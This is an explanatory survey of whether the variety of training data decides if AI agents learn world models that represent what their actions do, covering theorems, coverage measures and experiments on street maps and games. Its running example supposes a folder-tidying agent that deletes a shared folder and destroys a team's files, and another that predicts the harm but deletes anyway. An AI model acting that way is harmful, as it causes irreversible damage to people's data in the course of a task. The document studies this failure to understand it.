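# Whether training data coverage decides if agents represent the consequences of their actions

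## What it means to represent the consequences of an action

An agent, in artificial intelligence, is a system that observes an environment and takes actions in it to carry out a task. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate a computer are all agents. Most agents learn from recordings of earlier behaviour or from trial and error. An agent can choose well because it has learned what each action does to the world, or because it has learned which action usually follows which situation, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. While the situations stay familiar, an observer can't tell which of these the agent has learned. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent that has learned only which actions usually follow which situations may do damage that it had no means of predicting.

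Researchers disagree about what leads a learning system towards knowledge of consequences. One popular answer is the variety of its training data. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "variety" and "knowledge of consequences" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

The basic terms come from control theory and reinforcement learning. A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment. The transition function gives the next state for each state and action, or the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Real agents seldom see the full state, so Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of the agent's observations and actions so far.

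### An agent that tidies folders

Suppose a company wants an agent to tidy the folders on its employees' computers. The agent can rename, archive or delete each folder. The state consists of each folder's name and contents, and the accounts that list it. A private folder appears in one account, while a shared folder appears in several, all of which point to a single copy on a server. Archiving a folder hides it from one user's listing without affecting anyone else. Deleting a folder destroys the copy, so a shared folder disappears from every account that lists it.

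The company trains the agent on recordings of a careful expert. In these sessions the expert deletes private folders of temporary files, which all happen to have names beginning with "tmp", and archives everything else that is out of use. The expert never deletes a shared folder. The usual way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ to maximise

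Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t, g),

the summed log probability of the actions the expert took. What happened after an action is nowhere a target in that sum.

Suppose two agents both reproduce the expert's sessions perfectly. Agent M predicts what each command would do and picks the one that frees the most space without destroying files someone still needs. Agent N deletes a folder if its name begins with "tmp" and archives it otherwise.

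| Folder | Type | Expert's action in training | Agent M | Agent N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tmp_render | private | delete | delete | delete |
| photos_2024 | private | archive | archive | archive |
| budget_2025 | shared | archive | archive | archive |
| tmp_budget | shared | no such folder | archive | delete |

Agent N has a shortcut policy, meaning that it does well on the training distribution by using a regularity that does not depend on what actions do. In the last row, a whole team loses its budget drafts as a result. Such a case can arise just because a colleague renames a folder. The agent can also create unfamiliar situations itself. Zhu points out that a cloned policy learns from histories the expert produced but runs on histories its own actions produce, so one early mistake can lead it into situations that the recordings hardly contain.

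How could Agent M know what "delete" does to a shared folder, if no session shows it? Say the sessions include renames of shared folders, after which the new name appears in the colleagues' listings too. An agent that infers from this that one copy lies behind all the listings can work out the effect of a deletion. The recordings permit the inference without rewarding it, because M and N earn exactly the same score. (Theorists have a formal version of this argument from missing data.)

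M has a world model, which N lacks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation P̂ of the transition function P whose error is at most some bound ε, so that |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε. A world model may be explicit, as a separate predictor that the agent or its designers can query, or implicit, contained in the policy itself. The definition allows for partial knowledge. An agent's model may be accurate for "archive" everywhere but for "delete" only on private folders, so it helps to ask about particular transitions rather than whether an agent "has a world model".

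### Encoding, predicting and choosing

Other researchers use the term "world model" for something weaker. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network contains a simplified floor plan marked with the robot's position. They explicitly leave the effects of actions to future work. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it contains a world model, and some of the apparent conflicts in the literature come from this difference in definitions.

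It helps to distinguish three abilities an agent may have: encoding the current state, predicting the next state for a given action, and using that prediction to choose an action.

An agent can easily encode a fact about its situation without predicting what its actions will do. For example, a folder agent's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an output, might cleanly distinguish shared folders from private ones, and its policy might be to archive every shared folder. This agent would handle tmp_budget correctly. But it couldn't answer if the user asked which command would free space on the server, because it has learned to recognize shared folders and archive them, but not what effects its commands have.

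An agent can also predict a consequence correctly without the prediction affecting its choice. It could predict that five colleagues will lose their files and delete the folder anyway, either because it chooses only by how tidy one user's listing will be or because nothing connects its predictions to its choices. Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, but they add that the proof does not establish that the agent uses that model to plan.

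Some predictors leave the action out. A model trained to predict the next screen from recordings of the expert's sessions may become very accurate, but it will also predict that shared folders always survive, because they always do in the recordings. Zhu notes that predictors of this type average over the behaviour in their data, which limits their use for planning. The folder agent needs a prediction of what happens if it deletes a folder, and a forecast of what usually happens next in the expert's sessions does not provide one. Even a perfect predictor can be useless for decisions. Zhu gives the example of an encoder that maps every history to the same constant, which makes the next representation trivial to predict.

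### Three kinds of coverage

"Variety of data" can also mean three different things. State coverage is the share of possible states that appear in the training data. Action coverage is the share of possible actions in those states that appear in the data along with their results. Environment coverage is how many different environments, interfaces and rule sets the data include.

A dataset can have one kind of coverage and lack another. Ten million expert sessions on the company's server might visit nearly every arrangement of folders and never include the deletion of a shared one. A technician with a snapshot of one small test account could try every command on every folder, restoring the snapshot after each trial, and get complete action coverage for a handful of states. Neither dataset would show that a different storage service treats "delete" on a shared folder as "remove from my account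 only". Short expert sessions on two hundred services would cover many interfaces, but perhaps still include no shared deletions. Adding tasks does not necessarily fill the gap either, because Zhu's notation separates tasks from environments, and a hundred tasks on one server all use the same transition function.

Expert data, the recorded behaviour of a competent actor, typically have weak action coverage, because competence partly means not taking certain actions. One remedy is random-walk data, generated by choosing among valid actions at random. However, when Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) generated random walks for planning puzzles such as Blocksworld, where an arm stacks blocks one at a time, they found that the walks kept doubling back. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, they report that, with a maximum length drawn between 2 and 11 steps,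 the number of distinct states was 80% of the walk's length in the median walk and 40% in the worst. They fixed this by forbidding any action that returns to a state already visited. This increases state coverage but must reduce action coverage somewhat, since the walks no longer contain moves that undo earlier ones.

*pico-WAM* (2026) shows how much action coverage can matter in a small world-action model, which learns to predict actions and their outcomes together. After training on demonstrations alone, the model's predictions under random actions were on average worse than a baseline that set the action to zero. Adding counterfactual branches, which show the results of alternative actions, cut the prediction error roughly threefold. The model had apparently learned little from the demonstrations about actions the demonstrator would not take. The study covers one small model, so the size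 of the effect may not carry over to other models.

### How researchers measure it

Looking at an agent's ordinary performance will not separate M from N, so researchers have built more pointed tests.

The simplest test checks whether the next move an agent proposes is legal, such as a permitted chess move or a street that exists. This can miss consequences, since a legal action may have any result. Deleting tmp_budget, for example, is legal. The test is also lenient, because an agent needs only one legal move at a time. *Internalized Experience* (2026) includes a stricter version, in which a language model must produce the complete set of valid actions and gets no credit for a partial one. The best of three fine-tuned Qwen models did this in 88% of Blocksworld cases but only 23% of cases in Logistics, another standard planning domain, so a good score in one domain is apparently weak evidence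 of a good score in another.

Another test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to valid and invalid actions. Emami and colleagues had a fine-tuned language model write a plan. They then cut the plan at a random step, appended each candidate next action in turn, and recorded the log probability that the model assigned to the appended words. A model that has learned the rules should rank the valid actions above the invalid ones. But if a model was trained on experts, its probabilities depend on whether an action is advisable as well as whether it is possible. An expert-trained folder agent will give a shared deletion a very low probability, as it would a command that does not exist.

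A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a fact such as the current state from a network's activations. Emami and colleagues found that probes could sometimes separate valid from invalid actions in models whose output probabilities separated them poorly, so the ranking test can underrate a model. Probes can also overrate a model, because the fact may already be in the input. If the folder listing prints the word "shared" beside each shared folder, a probe will succeed on almost any network that keeps the word. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only when no equally simple function can read it directly from the input data.

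A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the fact, but interventions on activations can test this. Researchers overwrite the part of the activations that encodes the state, for example changing "private" to "shared", and check whether the output changes as if the world had changed. If the probability of "delete" falls, the network was using the fact. But the agent that archives whatever is shared would also pass this test, without representing what deletion does. Richens and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, arguing that requiring an agent to adapt consistently to every such intervention is close to assuming a causal world model from the start.

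Forced detours are another test of behaviour, in which the experimenter replaces one of the agent's choices with a different legal action and lets the agent continue from there. They matter most in the street-map experiments. An agent with a shortcut policy tends to fail once it is off its usual path. The experimenter cannot tell from a failure whether the agent lost track of the state, mispredicted a result or planned badly, and a success may only mean that the training data already covered the detour.

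The most direct way to test whether an agent represents the consequences of an action is to ask it to predict the next state. But Li and colleagues caution that a table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, and few people would call the table a model of the game. Next-state accuracy is therefore informative mainly for transitions that researchers have withheld from training, such as the shared deletion.

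### Three answers

On what makes an agent pass such tests, there are three main positions.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, claims that at a fixed architecture and compute budget, the diversity of physical experience in the training data determines how far a system can generalise in the physical world. In the team's view, architecture and compute affect only how efficiently the system approaches that limit. The team offers this as a premise, and comparing systems with the same architecture cannot show that a different architecture would have the same limit. The term "diversity" also doesn't distinguish between kinds of coverage. The team's main source of variety is the open internet, above all video, which shows an enormous range of states and environments but usually doesn't record the actions behind them. The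 team also warns that the events that matter most, including safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training corpus.

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that comes close enough to optimal on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its training or architecture. In the folder example, an agent that only tidies can rely on folder names. An agent that can also reliably, on request, free space on the server, clear a folder from every account, or clear it from only one account must encode the effects of "delete" in its policy. The theorem does not establish which training produces such an agent. The paper's demonstration used a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, with training data from a random policy, which gave much better action coverage than expert sessions usually do.

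Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, argues that the architecture and the training objective decide whether an agent represents the consequences of its actions. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a world model as "state, action, next state" and argues that a pure language model lacks one, so its makers must train it for every situation it may meet. His alternative, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns an abstract representation that drops unpredictable detail and a predictor that works inside that representation. An agent can then search for a sequence of actions whose predicted result matches a goal. In a lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that almost no current agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous (*In lecture at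 Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026).

That last claim is an assertion from a lecture by LeCun, whose company has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative. Zhu gives a reason to doubt it as a general statement about language models. Their training text is full of descriptions of actions and their results, so learning to predict the next word can include learning to predict consequences. LeCun has better evidence from driving. In a September 2026 keynote, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* gives in Chinese translation, he said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies hold billions of hours of recordings with the drivers' commands attached, and imitating those recordings has not produced a fully self-driving car. A defender of the data position could reply that billions of hours of competent driving mostly provide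 state coverage and contain very few examples of what happens when a driver does the wrong thing.

A more telling experiment varies the objective and keeps the data the same. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) trained models on 95% of the transitions in artificial worlds of 1,024 states. The remaining 5% followed logically from the others plus a rule that held throughout the world, for instance that "left" undoes "right". A folder agent is in the same position when it has seen renames reach every account and must work out what deletions do. Models that saw each intermediate state while predicting the next did no better than chance on the withheld transitions, and bigger models, bigger worlds and more compute did not help. When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states but kept the same paths, transformers, the network type behind language models,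 recovered at least 93% of the withheld transitions in these left-right worlds.

So the objective can determine whether a model represents the consequences of actions, even when coverage is held constant. The result also fits poorly with a simple version of LeCun's view, for two reasons. The objective that failed was next-state prediction, and recurrent and state-space networks showed much the same contrast as transformers, so architecture explains little of it. Hiding the intermediate states did not work for every rule, since no model learned that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start.

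Emami and colleagues instead varied the plans that a language model trained on, and found that broader state coverage generally improved its recovery of the puzzle's rules. Both factors therefore matter in at least some settings. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that a network's bias towards simple solutions, its training tasks and its architecture interact. The remaining disagreement is over how much each factor contributes when the training data contain no examples of the transition in question, such as the shared deletion.

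## What theory says an agent must learn

### The argument from missing data

The folder agent's training sessions never show the deletion of a shared folder. Suppose the company's server could work in either of two ways. Under a transition function P₁, deleting a shared folder destroys the only copy. Under P₂, it just removes the folder from one user's account. P₁ and P₂ agree about everything else. The likelihood of the recorded data D under a transition function P is a product over all recorded steps,

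L(P; D) = Π P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

P₁ and P₂ give the same value to every factor, so the two likelihoods are equal, and Bayes' rule leaves

Pr(P₁ | D) / Pr(P₂ | D) = Pr(P₁) / Pr(P₂).

Training does not change whatever preference the learner had between P₁ and P₂, and ten million more sessions of the same kind would not change it either.

A learner will infer the effect of deletions from that of renames only if it already favours worlds in which one mechanism explains both commands. A server with shared renames and private deletions fits the recordings equally well, so this argument still applies.

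In a neural network, these prior assumptions come from the architecture, the training objective and whatever the network learned earlier. For example, Detkov and Thomson's networks filled the gap differently when the objective changed. A language model may have learned how the storage service behaves from the service's manual, but then the manual is part of its training data.

An experiment in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the prior explicit. Agents took 4,000 random steps in a small artificial world, built a table of transition probabilities from what they saw, and planned with it. For transitions an agent had never visited, the table started from a uniform distribution, which is itself a guess that an untried action is equally likely to lead anywhere.

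### The coverage ratio

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on fixed recordings without further trials, has a standard way to measure how far a dataset falls short. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its steps on which a target policy π is in state s and takes action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of recorded steps with the same pair. The coverage ratio, or concentrability coefficient, is

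C = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

If a model's error on each pair is e(s, a), then

Σ d^π(s, a) e(s, a) ≤ C · Σ μ(s, a) e(s, a).

The model's average error can therefore grow by a factor of at most C when the agent moves from the recordings to the new policy.

Suppose 0.01% of recorded steps delete a shared folder, a new policy would do so on 2% of its steps, and no other state-action pair has a higher ratio. Then C = 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200. A model that gets every shared deletion wrong and everything else right errs on 0.01% of the recorded steps and 2% of the new policy's steps, the full 200-fold increase that C allows. If the recordings contain no shared deletions, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

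The ratio is about 1 for the expert's own policy, so it is of little concern to a designer who only wants to reproduce the expert. But an agent that is supposed to reject a deletion because of its consequences has to evaluate the policy it rejects, and that policy may have an infinite ratio.

The ratio also treats every pair as unrelated to the others. If the state includes the exact name of each folder, almost every folder the agent encounters will be new, and C will be infinite even for harmless work. C is not very useful until someone decides which states to treat as alike, which is again a prior assumption.

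### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

So data alone don't determine what an agent learns about actions it hasn't tried. Richens and colleagues instead ask what an agent must have learned if it performs well.

The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay fixed over time. The agent sees the full state and its policy is deterministic. It must also be able to get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible changes, so the theorem strictly applies to the folder server only if the agent can restore deleted folders from a backup.

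A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. The depth n of a goal is its number of sub-goals. Goals can also include alternatives joined by "or". An agent has failure rate δ if its probability of success on every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 54% of the time.

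The proof extracts transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a rename reaches the colleagues' listings at once with probability 0.3, and otherwise after a delay. A researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- open with an "archive" command, then rename a shared folder ten times, with at most k renames arriving at once;
- open with a "delete" command, then do the same, with more than k renames arriving at once.

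The opening command matters only because it commits the agent to one of the alternatives before it has seen any outcome. With k = 2, the first alternative succeeds with probability 0.38 and the second with 0.62. With k = 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35. A perfect agent therefore switches from "delete" to "archive" when k reaches 3, and the researcher estimates the probability as (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25, close to the true 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could switch at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62, and the estimate would then drop to 0.15.

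Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete transition function. The researcher needs only the agent's choices, not access to its internals.

### How accurate the model must be

The theorem bounds the error of each estimate by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The paper's appendix supports this formula. In N trials, the number of successes X has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)). An agent with failure rate δ can switch only at a value k* for which Pr(X ≥ k*) and Pr(X ≤ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, k* then lies within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the mean. Dividing this distance by N bounds the error in P̂. A goal with N trials has depth n = 2N + 1, so substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the formula.

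Richens and colleagues also state that the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n) for small δ and large n. The appendix derives this rate only where NP(1 − P) is much greater than 1, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. For P = 0.001 and goals of depth 50, NP(1 − P) is about 0.02, so the faster rate does not apply to rare outcomes at ordinary depths.

The general bound does apply to them, but it is weak. This is how it works out for δ = 0.1:

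| True probability P | Largest error at n = 50 | Error relative to P | Smallest n at which the bound is below P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 21% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 64% | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 212% | 222 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 673% | 2,222 |

An agent that treats a one-in-a-thousand outcome as impossible is wrong by only 0.001, well within the permitted error of 0.007. It still picks the better side of the bets used in the proof until the goals get very long. Betting that the outcome will never happen is better as long as 0.999^N is above one half, which holds for up to 692 trials, or a depth of 1,385. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn some low-probability transitions. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about accidents, because many accidents are rare outcomes of routine actions.

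A rare outcome is different from a rarely tried action, though. The bound is zero when P is exactly 0 or 1. If deleting a shared folder always destroys it, an agent competent at goals involving shared deletions must encode that effect exactly, even if people rarely delete one.

### Immediate goals

The formula breaks down at n = 1, and a second theorem shows that a different proof would not fix this. The theorem concerns agents that are optimal for goals they must achieve at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action gives the best chance of reaching each set of target states, but not how good that chance is. Richens and colleagues point out that its choices would also be optimal in a world where every action has the same effect, whatever that effect is. So an observer can't infer any limit on a transition probability from the policy.

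This result still allows short-sighted agents to know something about consequences. An agent that picks "delete" whenever someone asks it to clear a folder from every account has learned something useful about deletion, but it may not have learned anything that would let it estimate how often deletion works or chain deletion with other commands.

### What the experiment tested

In the paper's random world of 20 states and 5 actions, each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents built an explicit model from 500 to 10,000 random steps and then planned with it. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices. At depth 50, its average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

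The procedure recovered a fairly accurate model on average, even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. This is encouraging for the method, but the experiment can't show that good performance makes a world model emerge, because the agents had one from the start.

The results also show that an agent's training data limit how accurate a model can be recovered from it. The world has 100 state-action pairs, so 500 random steps try each pair about five times on average. For agents with that little experience, raising the goal depth from 50 to 600 only reduced the error from 0.157 to 0.155, because longer goals let the researcher read the agent's model more precisely but don't correct the errors in it.

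An agent need not use the encoded model to plan. A huge table listing the best first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without computing any consequences. The method can also underestimate what an agent has learned, because an agent with an accurate model but a poor planner will fail many goals, and little can then be inferred about its model from its choices.

### Random choices and hidden states

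Real agents often randomise and rarely see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. For randomising agents the proof requires δ < ½, because an agent can achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything, by tossing a coin between the two alternatives. Cifuentes also shows that for deterministic agents, much simpler goals with only two alternative sequences each are enough, and the error then shrinks as O(log n / n).

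In the extension to hidden states, the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent can therefore fulfil its side of a bet by wandering at random until it has made enough attempts, and it needs knowledge only for the opening choice. Cifuentes notes that an agent could achieve such a goal without realising it, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

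If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities at all. For example, an agent that manages folders might see only one user's listing and have goals that concern only what that listing shows. Archiving a folder and deleting it both remove it from the listing, so the agent can perform perfectly without distinguishing the two. A developer who scores the agent on what that user's screen shows would not notice that it can't tell them apart.

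*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that an agent has low average regret, rather than that it is competent on every goal. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible performance. This assumption is far more realistic, but the conclusion is also about an average. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so getting one completely wrong adds only 0.0005 to the mean error. An agent could therefore have a very low average error and still be wrong about shared deletions. Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

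An agent may also not know which environment it is in. Two storage services might look identical on screen but treat "delete" differently. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and any good policy has to pass through that state, then a near-optimal agent's memory in that state must differ between the two environments. As the agent approaches optimality, the overlap between the two distributions of memory contents must shrink to zero. The theorem does not require memory to separate the environments where one action is good enough in both. For example, an agent that always archives shared folders never has to find out which service it is using. Broad environment coverage therefore gives an agent a reason to learn the difference between environments only if some of its tasks depend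 on that difference.

### The criticism that knowledge comes in pieces

Lu and colleagues object to the idea of an agent that is competent at everything. They prove that if a deterministic policy is suboptimal and uses only the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse on some sufficiently deep goal. So no such agent can satisfy the original theorem's assumption at every depth.

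Richens and colleagues had already observed that their proof uses only n goals for each transition, so the objection limits the theorem's scope more than it undermines the theorem. Still, it is a reason not to interpret the theorem as showing that general agents have accurate models of everything.

Lu and colleagues therefore ask about one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its estimate for that transition has an error of at most

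1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.04 when P = 0.5, a clear improvement. When P = 0.001 it is about 0.012, twelve times P, so the local version doesn't help with rare outcomes either. The procedure also compares the agent's choices with the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so an examiner can use it to check whether an agent has learned something the examiner already knows, but not to discover dangers that nobody has measured.

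In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed this check, and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but with the same training it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper.

They also prove a behavioural counterpart of the argument from missing data. When an agent performs badly, one can always construct a false model of the world under which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who sees the folder agent delete a team's budget can't tell from that alone whether it mispredicted the result or planned badly.

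*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for robots that follow instructions. It argues that an agent able to achieve a set of intended outcomes, such as picking up an unobstructed block, must have a partial world model covering the actions that achieve them. A partial model may leave out some actions or parts of the state. Such a model may be enough to pick up the block, but what it leaves out can easily include a side effect.

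### Adapting to a changed world

All these results concern new goals, mostly in a world whose rules stay the same. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), studies agents that keep one goal while the world changes.

A person might decide whether to carry an umbrella by looking at a barometer. Years of barometer and weather records show how often low pressure readings and rain occur together. The records alone cannot establish whether the weather moves the needle or the needle moves the weather, because both possibilities are consistent with the same joint probabilities. The difference matters if somebody tampers with the barometer so that it gives a low reading on a sunny day. A person who has learned only the correlation will carry an umbrella, while one who knows that the weather moves the needle will ignore the reading.

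Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this type, an agent that responds optimally to a sufficiently large set of such changes must have learned the causal structure behind everything that affects its success. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its causal model is approximate, and when the regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. So even a complete record of which events occur together may not be enough to learn the causal structure without interventions or prior assumptions.

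The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as whether to carry an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather. It doesn't apply to the folder agent, because deleting a folder changes the server. Yamin and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential problems in which actions do affect the environment.

Richens and colleagues later found that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how each action changes the whole state. It needs to know which parts of the state cause which others only when someone interferes with one of them.

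### Shortcuts through automata

A network can also predict the right state without working through each step. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton has a finite set of states and a rule, q_t = f(q_{t−1}, a_t), that gives the new state from the previous state and the latest input. The obvious way to find the state after 1,000 inputs is to apply f 1,000 times, but a transformer processes all the inputs in parallel through a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than 1,000.

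One way around this is to treat each input as a table that maps every possible state to its successor. The network can combine neighbouring tables in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that ten rounds cover 1,024 inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate any finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For a large class of automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length.

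Some automata allow an even simpler method. If each "1" in the input flips a switch, the network can count the ones and check whether the total is odd, without having to represent the switch's intermediate positions.

"Shortcut" has a different meaning here than in "shortcut policy". Agent N's rule about "tmp" ignores what commands do, whereas combining the tables uses the complete transition function and gives the correct answer for every input of the given length. In practice, trained networks do not always learn such a general solution. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on random inputs to 19 automata and got nearly perfect accuracy on new inputs of the same kind, but accuracy fell when they made the inputs longer or changed how often each symbol appeared. A network that counts, for instance, may have learned the right answer only for the totals that were common in training.

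Random inputs to a small automaton quickly cover every action in every state, so the training data for these networks included every state-action pair. The networks still failed on unfamiliar sequences. Covering every transition therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will combine them correctly, which is one reason experimenters use forced detours.

### Coverage of tasks and coverage of data

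The theorems of Richens and colleagues and their successors assume an agent that is already competent across many goals, which is coverage of tasks. The argument from missing data and the coverage ratio concern coverage of data. Nobody has proved that training on diverse data must produce a world model.

This does imply a limit on what training can achieve. Suppose the folder agent has to bet, before it has tried anything, on whether deleting a shared folder removes it from every account. Its recordings are the same whether the server follows P₁ or P₂, so the same training run produces the same agent and the same bet, which is certain to lose on one of the two servers. To be competent on both, the agent would need either recordings that distinguish them or a chance to experiment first, and an experiment on a live server could delete the folder from every account.

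What a new task adds to the training data depends on the training method. Suppose the task is to free space on a server. An agent that learns by trial and error will probably try deleting things, including some it shouldn't, and the results become part of its training data. If the agent learns by imitation, the task adds only what the expert did.

Either kind of coverage can also occur without the other. A predictor trained on every command in every state of a small test server would have complete data coverage and perhaps an excellent model, but it couldn't pursue a goal. A planner could meet the theorem's conditions without any training data if a programmer typed in the server's rules by hand.

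## Experiments with models trained from scratch on street maps and board games

Street maps and board games suit this question because researchers know their transition functions exactly. They can list every street that leaves an intersection and every legal move in a chess position, and they can generate training data of any kind, from expert play to random moves. The networks in these experiments started from random weights, so they could not have learned the rules from a manual or a web forum.

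The networks also learned from sequences of moves alone, with no map or board. A taxi route is a list of compass directions, and a game is a list of squares. The effect of a move is visible only through the moves that are possible after it.

### Why a legal next move proves little

Early studies mostly checked whether a network's next move was legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show how misleading this test can be. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A column is a legal move until it fills up, so the state is just the number of disks in each column. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random always makes a legal move while no column is full, and on a board with 1,000 rows it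 proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

A perfect score on the next-move test would be conclusive, because Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that gives positive probability to exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence is also right about every longer continuation. But an almost perfect score may mean very little, because two different states can allow the same moves for a long time. Suppose the board has six rows, and the first column holds two disks in one game and three in another. In both games, the next disk can go in any of the seven columns. The difference only shows if the players drop four more disks into the first column, which is legal only in the first game.

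The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about automata, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not from the other. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea.

Sequence compression compares two different routes to the same state. On a regular grid, a taxi that drives north and then east reaches the same corner as one that drives east and then north, so a network that represents the results of turns should treat the two routes alike from then on. The team sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second route. If any turn fell below that threshold, the network failed on that pair of routes.

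Sequence distinction tests whether a network can tell apart two routes that lead to different states, using continuations that are legal after the first route but not after the second. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the continuations the network accepts only after the first route that are in fact legal only after that route.

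Each test can detect failures that the other misses. The random Connect-4 program treats all games alike, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is zero.

### Three ways to teach a network Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and the turns between them. For the first dataset, the team took the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and computed the shortest path between them. For the second, they added 50 versions of simulated traffic delays, which produced several near-optimal paths for the same ride. The third consists of random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns for up to about 100 steps, with the stopping point recorded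 as the destination.

The team also tested the networks with forced detours, replacing each chosen turn at a fixed probability with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens (turns and markers) | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
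| Network parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
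| Valid routes, 50% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path network found the true shortest path 97% of the time between origins and destinations it had never seen paired, but it handled detours poorly. At a detour rate of 1%, the share of valid routes fell by about a third. Training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes would include at least one replaced turn at that rate. This suggests that a single replaced turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

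The random-walk network was much less fragile. In a harsher test, the team replaced turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. At a detour rate of 75%, the random-walk network still completed 51% of routes, while the other two networks completed none.

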